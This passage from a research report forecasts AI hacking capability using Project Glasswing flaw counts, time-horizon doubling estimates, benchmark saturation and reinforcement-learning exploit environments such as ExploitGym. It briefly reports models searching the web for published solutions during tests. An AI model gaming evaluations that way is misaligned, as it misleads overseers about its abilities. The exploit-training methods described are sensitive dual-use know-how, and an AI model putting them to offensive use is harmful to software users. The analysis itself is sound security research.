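| Attack takes time | Defence has more bureaucracy |
| Attack risks escalation | Defence has systematic vulnerabilities, which recur in a pattern |
| Attackers are illegitimate | Defence has systemic vulnerabilities, which belong to the system as a whole |

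Scholars lean towards thinking that attackers have the advantage, but there is no consensus. Lohn expects AI to strengthen some of the arguments about who has the advantage, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged, and concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer. Because the outcome also depends on how good AI becomes and who can use it, Lohn considers five levels of progress, from today's systems to ones that break apparently hard limits, and three degrees of control over access.

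AI most clearly weakens the argument that attacking software takes time, because much of that time is spent looking for a way in. Bureaucracy and the need for reliability will probably hold defenders back for longer. A hospital has to test a patch that might stop its equipment before installing it, and a model that finds flaws faster does not shorten the test. Access to strong models may matter more than either factor, because an AI company can give them to defenders, who are legitimate users, and withhold them from everyone else.

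### What Project Glasswing found

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave a group of organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview to search for flaws in important software (Anthropic, 2026). The group had about 50 members at first, and Anthropic added about 150 more in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

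Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from late May, reports that the project's first partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within about a month. Several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 high or critical.

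Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws. It publishes running totals, so outsiders can follow flaws from discovery to patch. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the totals for reports and patches as of 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Average increase per day |
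|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 3 |

The daily figures are approximate because the November totals include finds by other Claude models and because Anthropic had by then removed many duplicate reports (*About this dashboard*, 2026). But the figures for the different steps are so far apart that small corrections would not change the overall pattern.

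Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the finds by November and confirmed 94% as real. That rate may not hold for the other 31,000 or so, because Anthropic gives priority to flaws that look serious, and it counts some flaws that maintainers already knew about or don't intend to fix.

Claude's severity ratings deserve more doubt. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% of the same flaws that severely. In May, reviewers had likewise confirmed only 62% of the flaws that Claude had rated high or critical. Cutting Claude's counts of serious flaws by about 40% seems reasonable and still leaves thousands. Garrity, who works for a company that sells vulnerability data, also found that Anthropic's headline total gave 421 patched flaws when its detailed ledger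 listed 202. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five findings, one of which was a vulnerability.

### Searching the same code again

Firefox is the best test of whether a better model finds more flaws in code that an earlier one has already searched. Mozilla used Claude Opus 4.6 to search version 148 and Mythos Preview to search version 150. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities, more than ten times as many as with the older model. The versions are close together, so most of the code was probably the same.

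Opus 4.6 ran out of flaws it could find in Firefox while others remained, so a forecaster who watched its finds dry up might have wrongly concluded that Firefox was nearly clean. The stock of flaws that searchers of a given skill can find can shrink, as it seems to have done in OpenBSD, and grow again when the searchers improve. This may explain why both sides of the old dispute had evidence. If Mozilla put similar effort into both searches, the gain in yield between them was as large as the drop that 23 years of hardening would produce at OpenBSD's rate.

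It is unclear whether models after Mythos Preview have done the same. The number of possible flaws in Anthropic's totals rose by 65% between May and November, but the company does not say which model found which flaws. It was also examining more projects, as the number with reported flaws rose from 281 to 680. A convincing test would be to run successive models on the same version of a program, with the same budget each time, and count the new flaws each finds.

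There is some evidence that different searchers now find the same flaws more often. Garrity counted 18 cases in which somebody had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it. This matters for an old argument of Rescorla's about whether to publish flaws at all. Publication helps users who install the patch, but it also tells attackers where to look. Let p be the chance that an attacker would otherwise find the flaw independently. Publishing then reduces the total damage only if

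p × (damage from secret use + damage from public use) > damage from public use

If p is 5.7%, RAND's figure, disclosure is the better choice only when secret use would do more than 16 times the damage of public use, so staying silent often looks better. If p is 50%, secret use only has to do more damage than public use. If attackers and defenders run similar models over the same code, p rises and defenders have much less time to withhold what they know.

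### Fixing and installing

Finding flaws used to be the slow step. Anthropic says the process is now limited by how quickly people can check each finding, write the report and design the patch. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers who were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to send its findings more slowly.

In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average is misleading because it can cover only flaws that maintainers had already fixed, which were the ones fixed quickly. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, and by 2 November maintainers had patched 629 of all the flaws it had ever reported. Even if all 629 were reported by 22 May, about 60% of the early reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later. The true share may be somewhat lower, because Anthropic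 misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement, and some of the early reports were probably duplicates. Finders customarily keep a flaw's details private for about 90 days, so many of these flaws have stayed unpatched past the usual period of secrecy.

Flaws can be fixed faster than this. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for businesses, its customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, or about 100 a day. Those companies were repairing their own code, so they did not have to persuade a volunteer in another organisation to read a report. Mozilla, which has paid staff and a mature process, fixed all 271 of its Firefox flaws. The difference between 3 patches a day and 100 therefore seems to depend more on who owns the code than on how hard the flaws are to fix.

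Users then have to install the patch, and this is the stage with the least data. Rescorla noted that many machines stay vulnerable for months after a flaw becomes public. Product design causes part of the delay. A later RAND study found that minor updates come out every 20 days on average for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems. If updates are evenly spaced and a fix is finished at a random time, it waits on average about 10 days for the next phone update and 89 days for the next industrial one. Larger updates may add to the delay if customers test them before use. Anthropic reports that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times the usual number of patches.

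By November, maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and users had installed patches for even fewer. That is far below the one half that defenders need in the 100-flaw example before more searching begins to help them. The share for Firefox is probably well above half, since Mozilla fixed what it found. The same model could leave one program safer and another more exposed, depending on whether the flaws it finds are fixed and the fixes installed.

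### Which parts a forecaster can project

Finding flaws is the easiest part to forecast, because it increasingly depends on what AI models can do, which researchers measure directly with time horizons. Installing fixes is also predictable, because update cycles for phones and industrial equipment depend on how people build and run them and will probably change slowly. A forecaster can therefore use a separate typical delay for each kind of product.

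The effort needed to attack a single named target is much harder to predict, because one discovery can suddenly change it. Even professional attack planners face wide uncertainty. RAND estimated that keeping at least five cyber weapons working for five years would cost a US programme between $125 million and $375 million. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how long a given vulnerability will last.

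How fast flaws are fixed matters most to the forecast at the moment, but it shows no clear trend. In November, 4,458 flaws that Anthropic had reported were still waiting for a patch. If Anthropic stopped reporting new ones, maintainers would need about four years to clear them at 3 a day, or about six weeks at the 100 a day that companies managed on their own code. The actual rate will depend on money, staff and how far maintainers come to trust patches written by AI.

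## Time horizons: measuring how fast AI gets better at hacking

Time horizons measure an AI's ability in hours of skilled human work, the same unit as required effort. Since 2025, a software engineer working alone, the research organisation Lyptus Research and the UK's AISI have each estimated how fast the horizon grows on hacking tasks, and all found that it doubles in less than a year. Two models from April 2026 then did far better than AISI's trend implied. Their results can be used to check how well such a trend works as a forecast.

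### From task times to a doubling time

Researchers start by collecting hacking tasks that take an expert anywhere from a few seconds to about a day. They time experts on these tasks or, where that costs too much, estimate how long an expert would need. A short task might be to write a single command. Many of the longer ones are capture-the-flag problems, in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The researchers then give the same tasks to each AI model and record which ones it completes.

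For each model, they fit a curve of success against task length:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − log₂ T)))

T is the time a human needs for the task, θ is the model's ability, and a sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from one minute to two counts as much as going from one hour to two. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) explains that the formula comes from exam design, where it puts students who sat different exams on a single scale. METR's contribution was to measure a question's difficulty by the time a human needs to answer it.

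When log₂ T equals θ, the chance of success is 50%, so the 50% horizon is 2^θ. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so a × (θ − log₂ T) must equal ln 4, or about 1.39. The 50% horizon is therefore 2^(1.39/a) times as long as the 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a fivefold difference for software tasks, which corresponds to an a of about 0.6. A model with that slope and a 50% horizon of one hour would complete 80% of 12-minute tasks, just over a third of two-hour tasks and about one in seven eight-hour tasks.

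The last step is to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line, usually only to the models that were the best available at release. The slope of that line gives the doubling time.

Measuring a model's time horizon requires some tasks it solves and some it fails. If it solves nearly all of them, the results show that its horizon is long but not how long.

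### Three estimates for hacking

Peters, a software engineer, paid for the study personally and published it in July 2025 as a rough research note. It covered nine models, from GPT-2 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 552 tasks from five collections. Only 90 of the tasks came from collections that include tasks longer than ten minutes. Each model had one attempt per task and, on the capture-the-flag problems, could take at most 15 or 25 actions, such as running a command. The best models had a 50% horizon of about 6 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every five months.

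The 6-minute figure may well be too low. Peters estimated most of the human times with help from an AI model. The only measured times were for 40 hard competition problems, and each was the time the first team took to solve the problem. The fastest team in a global competition is much quicker than a typical expert, so the problems look easier than they are and the model gets too little credit for solving them. In a discussion of the study, Peters agreed that this could explain much of why the hacking horizon was only a tenth of METR's horizon for software.

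Other errors pushed the estimate up. Many of the problems were almost certainly in the models' training data, and Peters several times caught models searching the web for published solutions. The results were also very noisy. The small model o4-mini came out slightly ahead of the larger o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, most likely by chance.

Lyptus Research published a more careful study in 2026. It used 291 tasks, and ten professional hackers helped calibrate the time estimates. *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) quotes its main results. The doubling time was 9.8 months for leading models released since 2019, but 5.7 months for those released since 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest leading models in the study, had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trend lines. The best open-weight model, GLM-5, was 5.7 months behind the leaders.

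Peters's doubling time of five months and Lyptus's of 5.7 months cover different periods, so they agree less than they appear to. Peters's models go back to 2019, and for models since 2019 Lyptus found 9.8 months, almost twice as long. The difference seems to come mostly from the oldest models. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives Lyptus's horizon for GPT-2 as 30 seconds. Extending Peters's trend back to GPT-2 gives a few hundredths of a second, which is shorter than any task in the study. Peters gave the two oldest models a score of zero on the capture-the-flag problems without running them, which seems fair but gives little indication of how weak they were. The two studies are also not independent, because Lyptus used all five of Peters's collections and added two more.

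Lyptus and Peters differ even more on the length of the horizon. Lyptus's figure for early 2026 is 3.1 hours. If the horizon doubled every 5.7 months, it would have been about 70 minutes in June 2025, while Peters's figure for that month is 6 minutes. The true June 2025 figure on Lyptus's scale was probably somewhat lower than 70 minutes, because the newest models it tested were above the trend. With a doubling time of 5.7 months, a tenfold difference equals about 19 months of growth.

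AISI built its own set of hacking tasks. It timed human experts on more than a third of them and had experts estimate the times for the rest. AISI reports 80% horizons, and lets each model read and write up to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt at a task. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to every 4.7 months for models since late 2024, when companies began to release "reasoning" models that work through a problem in writing before they answer.

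### How the choice of period changes the rate

METR's estimate of the doubling time for software tasks has also fallen from the seven months that Kwa and colleagues found. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a revised set of tasks, estimated 131 days (4.3 months) for models since 2023. AISI used METR's data on 80% horizons since late 2024 to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included.

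The table applies these estimates to the earlier example of a 4-hour horizon and a 256-hour target, with fixed security.

| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Wait until crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, hacking | 2019 to mid-2025 | 5 months | 30 months |
| Lyptus, hacking | 2019 to early 2026 | 9.8 months | 59 months |
| Lyptus, hacking | 2024 to early 2026 | 5.7 months | 34 months |
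| AISI, hacking | up to November 2025 | 8 months | 48 months |
| AISI, hacking | late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months | 28 months |
| METR, software | 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 42 months |
| METR, software | since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 25 months |

The waits range from about two years to almost five, and much of the variation comes from the period used to estimate the growth rate. Lyptus's two rates come from the same tasks and method, but they imply waits that differ by more than two years. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) makes the same point about METR's data, where the doubling time was around 135 days in 2025, about 185 days in 2024 and closer to 210 days over the longer run.

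For a forecast of the next year or two, the recent rates are the better choice. The models from 2019 were so weak that their horizons are mostly guesswork, yet they have a large effect on the slope of the line because they sit at its far end. A short period contains few models, however, so a single one could skew the estimate. AISI tested this by leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This suggests that the estimate doesn't depend heavily on any single model, but it can't show whether the period as a whole was unusual.

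Hacking and software horizons have recently grown at nearly the same rate. This is some evidence that the hacking trend reflects general progress in AI and is not just a product of the tests. The evidence would be stronger if the two measurements were independent, but both trends are based mostly on the same models from the same few companies.

### Larger token budgets

A horizon also depends on how many tokens the model may use. Lyptus gave each model 2 million per task. When it reran GPT-5.3 Codex's failed tasks with 10 million, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the recent rate Lyptus measured. Part of the gain may have come from the second attempt, since rerunning only the failed tasks can raise a score but never lower it.

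Attackers can choose their own budgets. A forecaster who treated 3.1 hours as the model's limit would have underestimated it by more than a factor of three on the day of its release. AISI says that its cap understates what models can do. It keeps the cap to compare new models with old ones, and because without the cap models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon.

AISI finds that recent models gain disproportionately from larger token budgets, so the cap makes progress look slower than it is. If more tokens helped every model by the same factor, the cap would lower the whole line but leave the doubling time unchanged. Suppose two models came out a year apart, and the newer one has four times the horizon of the older one under the cap, for an apparent doubling time of six months. If a larger budget would multiply the newer model's horizon by 3.4 and do nothing for the older one,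 the real ratio is almost 14, and the doubling time is a little over three months. Lyptus also thinks its own figures understate the rate of progress.

Comparing models at equal token budgets also leaves out price. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports tests of Mythos Preview by XBOW, a company that sells AI tools for finding security flaws. XBOW found the model unusually precise per token but expensive, and giving GPT-5.5 more time often worked as well or better for less money. An attacker with a fixed amount to spend would therefore have gained less from Mythos Preview than a comparison at equal tokens suggests.

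### The trend tested as a forecast

In AISI's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview a little over six months later, on 7 April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Over that time, the horizon would grow to 28 minutes at AISI's November rate and to 41 minutes at its February rate.

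AISI has six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt within the token cap. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and also completed the sixth after AISI removed the cap. Extrapolated from Sonnet 4.5, the 80% horizon would have reached eight hours in about August 2027 at the February rate, or about January 2029 at the November rate.

Six tasks is a small sample, but luck is not a plausible explanation for this result. If the February trend had been right, the model would have had an 80% horizon of 41 minutes. With the slope that Kwa and colleagues found for software, it would complete an eight-hour task about 32% of the time. With one attempt at each task, it would complete all six about once in 900 tries. The exact odds depend on AISI's own slope, which may be different.

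A better objection is that Sonnet 4.5 may not lie on AISI's trend line. AISI published the line only as a chart, without an equation, so nobody else can recalculate the forecast exactly. If the line was at twice Sonnet 4.5's time horizon when that model came out, the chance of six successes rises to about 1%, and at four times it rises to about 5%. But the four-times case would put Sonnet 4.5 more than nine months behind the leading models at release, which is hard to believe. GPT-5.5's results also make a fluke less likely.

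The trend therefore failed as a forecast within about two months of AISI's latest estimate, though AISI describes the fitted curve as "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". AISI says its evidence cannot show when AI will reach any particular level of ability. It also says it cannot yet tell whether the two models are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

AISI has responded to doubts about the numbers by saying that it finds rapid growth whichever models, methods or independent data it looks at. That is right, and every estimate in the table supports it. This is enough for someone who only needs to know whether to improve their defences soon, but forecasting when AI will reach a given level of capability requires the rate of growth, and the published rates differ by more than a factor of two.

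Software forecasts also underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, the METR researcher who wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, predicted that the best 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would be under about 15 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for Opus 4.5, which had come out two and a half months earlier. The newest models Lyptus tested were also above its trend lines. Because these errors all underestimated progress, a forecaster who uses a fitted doubling time should probably expect the crossing somewhat earlier than the formula gives.

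### How large the jump was

Six successes out of six show that Mythos Preview is far better than the trend, but they don't determine its time horizon precisely. A model that completes such tasks 80% of the time would complete all six about a quarter of the time, and one with a success rate of only 61% would do so one time in twenty. The results also don't put an upper limit on the horizon, because AISI's longest task takes 12 hours. A model with a 15-hour horizon could get the same results as one with a 150-hour horizon.

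Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measured the jump differently in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen hacking tests into a single index and compared new models with the trend since early 2025. It found that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

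That is a much smaller lead than the 17 months that the February rate gives for an eight-hour horizon. At that rate, a 7-month lead would put Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at just under two hours, and the chance of six successes out of six would be about one in 40. A 13-month lead would put the horizon at about four and a half hours and the chance at about one in eight. The two results are therefore compatible if the true lead was near the top of Epoch AI's range. They are not fully independent, because Epoch AI's index includes some of AISI's test results.

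Some of the public disagreement about Mythos Preview came from confusing two versions. An early version was close to GPT-5.5 on hacking tests, while the version Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger. Many of the tests people first used to compare the April version with GPT-5.5 were also so easy that both models scored near the maximum. Epoch AI could see the difference only because other researchers had since released harder tests.

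Most of the tests in Epoch AI's index measure how well a model builds exploits. Epoch AI knows of no test of finding flaws in source code on which the best models still have room to improve. Counts of real-world vulnerability reports are a poor substitute because they also depend on spending. Across 21 organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, but Project Glasswing had also provided up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. The 7-month lead is therefore evidence about building exploits and should not be used to forecast how fast AI will find flaws.

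### Errors in the human times

Every time horizon depends on how long people take to complete the tasks, and researchers know this least well for the longest tasks, which now matter most. AISI has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks, and estimates used in place of timings can be too high or too low.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much such errors matter for software. METR takes the average time of the people who succeeded at a task and treats it as exact. Counting the people who tried and failed raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks are harder than the successful attempts suggest. If all the human times were off by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

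If time horizons double every 4.2 months, changing the estimated horizon by a factor of 2.3 shifts the date it is forecast to reach a given length by only five months. For a length six doublings away, a 10% error in the doubling time shifts that date by less than three months.

One possible error would matter more, and ErnestScribbler could not test for it without more data from METR. The people who attempted the harder tasks may have been more skilled than those who attempted the easy ones. If they were twice as fast, a task listed at 8 hours would take an ordinary expert 16. A horizon that rose from 15 minutes to 8 hours in two years would appear to have doubled five times, once every 4.8 months. If ordinary experts had set the times for every task, it would have doubled six times, once every 4 months.

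This error is likely in hacking competitions, because the hardest problems attract the best teams and only the fastest team's time counts. If it also occurs in other hacking tests, the doubling times measured from them are too long.

### When models outgrow the tests

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. The real maximum can be below 100%. Epoch AI treats 95% as the highest possible score on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 past vulnerabilities, because about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to work from. It uses 65% for ExploitGym because its developers think that only 60% to 70% of the flaws in the test let a model take full control. A chart of raw scores on either test would seem to show progress slowing as models approached the real maximum.

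Saturation also makes the estimates much less precise. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range that spans more than a year of progress at recent rates.

Even hard tests soon become too easy for AI. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Stanford's annual AI Index, which found that tests meant to be difficult for years are "saturated in months". David Slater of Armadin, a company that uses AI to attack its clients' systems as a test, said that its agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. Slater has a product to sell, but AISI has had similar trouble with its private tests. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that by December, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built. METR has the same problem outside hacking. Its November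 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that abilities relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure.

Adding longer tasks would keep the test useful for only a little longer. If AISI's longest task took 24 hours instead of 12, the test would stay useful for one more doubling, which is less than five months at the February rate. Timing people also takes more work as tasks get longer. Having three experts complete each of 20 tasks of 100 hours would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of work for one person. By the time the experts finished, the best models' time horizons might have passed 100 hours.

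*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* recommends tests that get harder as models improve, for instance by having AI systems attack and defend against each other. Such a contest has no upper limit on difficulty, but a win over another AI doesn't show how many hours a human expert would need. AISI already reports some results without hours. Its comparison of open-weight and closed models gives the share of 70 hacking tasks that each model solved, and finds that GLM-5.2 does about as well as the best models released four months before it. Epoch AI's index doesn't use hours either. These measures can rank models and show how far one is behind another, but the crossing formula needs the AI's ability and the target's required effort in the same unit. A forecaster therefore has to convert the scores into hours of human work, and few timed tasks are left for doing that with the strongest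 models.

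## Offline training environments for finding and exploiting flaws

Practice is one likely cause of the improvement in AI hacking measured by the doubling times in the previous section. An offline training environment is an isolated copy of vulnerable software in which a model can attempt attacks repeatedly while a program checks each result. AI developers can now buy such environments in bulk. A shortage of practice may have been holding models back, and if so, hacking ability could soon grow faster than its past trend. However, the main public studies measure how good finished models are, so they don't show how much this kind of training improved them.

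### How an environment works

*Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities* (Brumley, 2026) describes the basic design. David Brumley is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and the chief AI and science officer of Bugcrowd, a security company that sells training environments. The designer puts a program with at least one confirmed flaw into a container, a sealed package that also holds the exact versions of the other software the program needs. The model receives a task and a few tools for reading and writing files and running commands inside the container. It submits evidence of a flaw, such as an input that crashes the program. A separate program tests the submission and scores it, and the next attempt starts from a fresh copy of the container.

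Developers use the scores for reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the training software adjusts the model so that whatever it did in the better attempts becomes more likely. In a simple version, the software runs the same task many times and calculates

advantage of an attempt = its score − the average score of all attempts at that task

The adjustment makes the steps of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing.

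Tasks therefore have to be the right difficulty. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success in a batch of 100. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the chance falls to 1%, and nearly all the computing time is wasted.

Partial credit helps models learn hard tasks. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the exploitation of a browser flaw into 16 steps, from running the faulty code to taking full control, and a program checks each step. Lee and Brumley built this scale to test models, but it would work equally well as a training reward. A model that sometimes crashes the browser but never gains full control could still learn from which of its attempts got further.

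### Why hacking suits this kind of training

A program can check within seconds whether an input crashed a browser or whether a model obtained a secret it should not be able to read, whereas judging a legal argument takes a lawyer. Failed attempts also cost little. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues gave AI models 898 real flaws to exploit, and GPT-5.5 took an average of 70 minutes and cost about $35 per flaw. One attempt at every flaw therefore cost about $31,000. The attempts would take 44 days one after another, but if enough machines ran them in parallel, they would finish within the two-hour time limit for each flaw.

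No defender sees practice in an offline environment. Someone who practises on a real company's network risks setting off an alarm or going to prison, and each failed attempt may show the company what to fix.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has advised the foundation Open Philanthropy on AI, made some of these points in two 2023 podcast interviews. In Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, he said that computer science suits AI training because a model can work entirely inside a computer and get rapid feedback, without the risk of killing someone that comes with driving a car. He said AIs could also write enormous numbers of programming problems for themselves and let the computer check the answers. Ideally the problems would be neither too easy nor too hard, because if a model always succeeds or always fails, its results don't show which choices were better.

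Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* comes close to describing a hacking environment. Shulman imagined training an AI to take over a computer with no network connection and make a blue banana appear on its screen. The banana would prove that the attack had worked, even if nobody understood how. He suggested this as a way to test whether safeguards hold against an AI trying its best to defeat them. Neither of these passages goes as far as the prediction that AI will find exploits faster than past trends imply.

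### Practising on old flaws and searching for new ones

A developer can use a private copy of a program to train a model on known flaws, which may make the model better at attacking other software too. Someone can also use a finished model to search a private copy for unknown flaws. The search may find a way into that program, but it doesn't make the model more skilled.

In the crossing formula, training raises H, the AI's time horizon. A successful search lowers S, the effort required for one target, until the maker fixes the flaw and users install the patch. The earlier section on software flaws describes such searches of Firefox and open-source software. An attacker can search any program they can download or buy, and doesn't need to touch the real target until the exploit works. A bank's internal network is safer from this kind of search because outsiders have no copy of it.

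Brumley describes a system that searches open-source software for new flaws and turns them into training environments. Because nobody has published these flaws, a model can't solve the environments by remembering someone else's exploit. Better models should find more flaws, which can then become training environments for the next model.

### Why past trends might be too slow

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that security has long depended on a shortage of skilled attackers. A sophisticated exploit took deep expertise and a lot of manual work, so attackers either concentrated on a few valuable targets or used generic tools against thousands. At RAND's median of 22 days per exploit, one person working all year would finish about 17. AI could progress faster because copies of a model can attempt hundreds in an afternoon,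 and training can build the lessons from all those attempts into a single new model.

Figures from when people searched for flaws, such as RAND's rediscovery rate, depend on how many experts were searching and how fast they worked. If machines replace those experts, the figures won't predict future rates well, as Project Glasswing's results already suggest.

But this is a much weaker reason to expect AI to improve faster than its own trend. Time horizons measure what AI models can do, and the number of human hackers never limited that in the same way. AISI's latest doubling time covers the period since late 2024, when reinforcement learning was already central to how companies trained their best models. Some of that training probably involved hacking. AI would beat this trend only if training environments improved models faster than they already do.

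Zhuo and colleagues focus mostly on cost. An attacker can profit from an AI that fails at most attempts if each attempt is cheap and there are thousands of targets. This would increase the number of attacks without making the crossing happen earlier.

### What ExploitGym found

Wang and colleagues collected 898 flaws that developers had already fixed. Of these, 520 came from ordinary programs, 193 from the core of the Linux operating system and 185 from V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it. It had two hours and one attempt to build an exploit that captured a secret by running code without permission. An AI judge then decided whether the exploit had used the intended flaw.

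The main tests ran with standard defences switched off. Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful ones with the defences on.

| Model | Secrets captured | Through the intended flaw | Still successful with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
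| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

The best model exploited 17% of the flaws as intended. Standard defences stopped 71% of its exploits, 94% of GPT-5.4's and all of those from the four weakest models. A test without defences therefore understates how much the models would differ against real software.

The scores date from May 2026 and are probably too low even for the models of that time. With six hours per flaw, Mythos Preview reached 204 successes and was still gaining, while Opus 4.6 stopped at 16. Judging errors inflate the scores, but by less. Claude was the only judge for the Mythos Preview runs, and in a check against human experts it wrongly accepted 2 of 28 exploits that used an unrelated flaw. At that rate, Mythos Preview's 157 should be about 152.

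Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6, partly, it seems, because it was less persistent. It often decided early that a flaw was not exploitable, and it averaged 54 model calls per task, compared with 286 for Opus 4.6. Training a model only to keep trying could raise its score considerably.

### The study of 41 flaws in V8

Lee and Brumley tested nine models on 41 known V8 flaws with all the usual defences on. Each model received the patch, which shows where the flaw was, and had 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one tool use. These are hard targets, and Google offers $10,000 per flaw to the first researcher who submits a working exploit.

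The eight publicly available models nearly always ran the faulty code, and they often crashed the program. Of these models, only GPT-5.5 gained full control, on one flaw, and it needed OpenAI's own agent software. Mythos Preview, which was not public, gained full control on 18 of the 41 flaws.

Brumley's talk gives very different figures, 30 of 41 for Mythos Preview and 68% for GPT-5.5. The write-up of the talk notes the conflict but doesn't explain it. The paper's figures are the better guide to how the models compared in May, because ExploitGym found a similar gap with a different set-up. With defences on, Mythos Preview exploited 17 of ExploitGym's V8 flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 3. The talk's higher figures may come from allowing more attempts or larger budgets. If so, GPT-5.5 was much closer to Mythos Preview than the paper suggests, and the size of the gap depended heavily on those limits.

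### Environments for sale

According to SiliconANGLE's *Bugcrowd launches reinforcement learning environments to train AI on real software vulnerabilities* (2026), Bugcrowd began selling its environments on 21 May 2026. The company claims to have hundreds of thousands of them, all built from real open-source software, and says developers of large language models were already using them. The tasks include finding flaws, triggering them, judging whether an attacker could exploit them, and writing fixes. Brumley says the company supplies some partners with up to 10,000 environments a month.

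These are a supplier's claims about its own product, and the number of environments is weak evidence of their quality, since a strong model might learn nothing from a hundred thousand easy crashes. Brumley also has a commercial interest in the V8 study, because Bugcrowd released the test that shows what models still can't do and sells training meant to fix those weaknesses. Lee and Brumley have published their code and the transcripts for the public models, so others can check most of the work. They withheld the transcripts for Mythos Preview, partly because these contain new exploits, so its 18 successes are harder to verify.

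Brumley does not claim full credit for AI's progress at hacking. Neither the V8 study nor ExploitGym could show how much training environments contributed to it, because both compare finished models that differ in size, data and many other respects.

A convincing experiment would train one copy of a model on hacking environments, train another copy on ordinary programming with the same amount of computing power, and test both on flaws disclosed after the training ended. AI companies could do this fairly easily, but outsiders would struggle to find enough new flaws. The 185 V8 flaws in ExploitGym come from reports since 2024, or perhaps seven a month, so only about 20 would be available three months after a model's training ended. A model that can exploit 44% of such flaws, as Mythos Preview did in the V8 study, could easily exploit as few as 5 or as many as 13 of those 20 by chance. A supplier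 that finds thousands of unpublished flaws could hold back a few hundred for a much better test.

### Cheating the check

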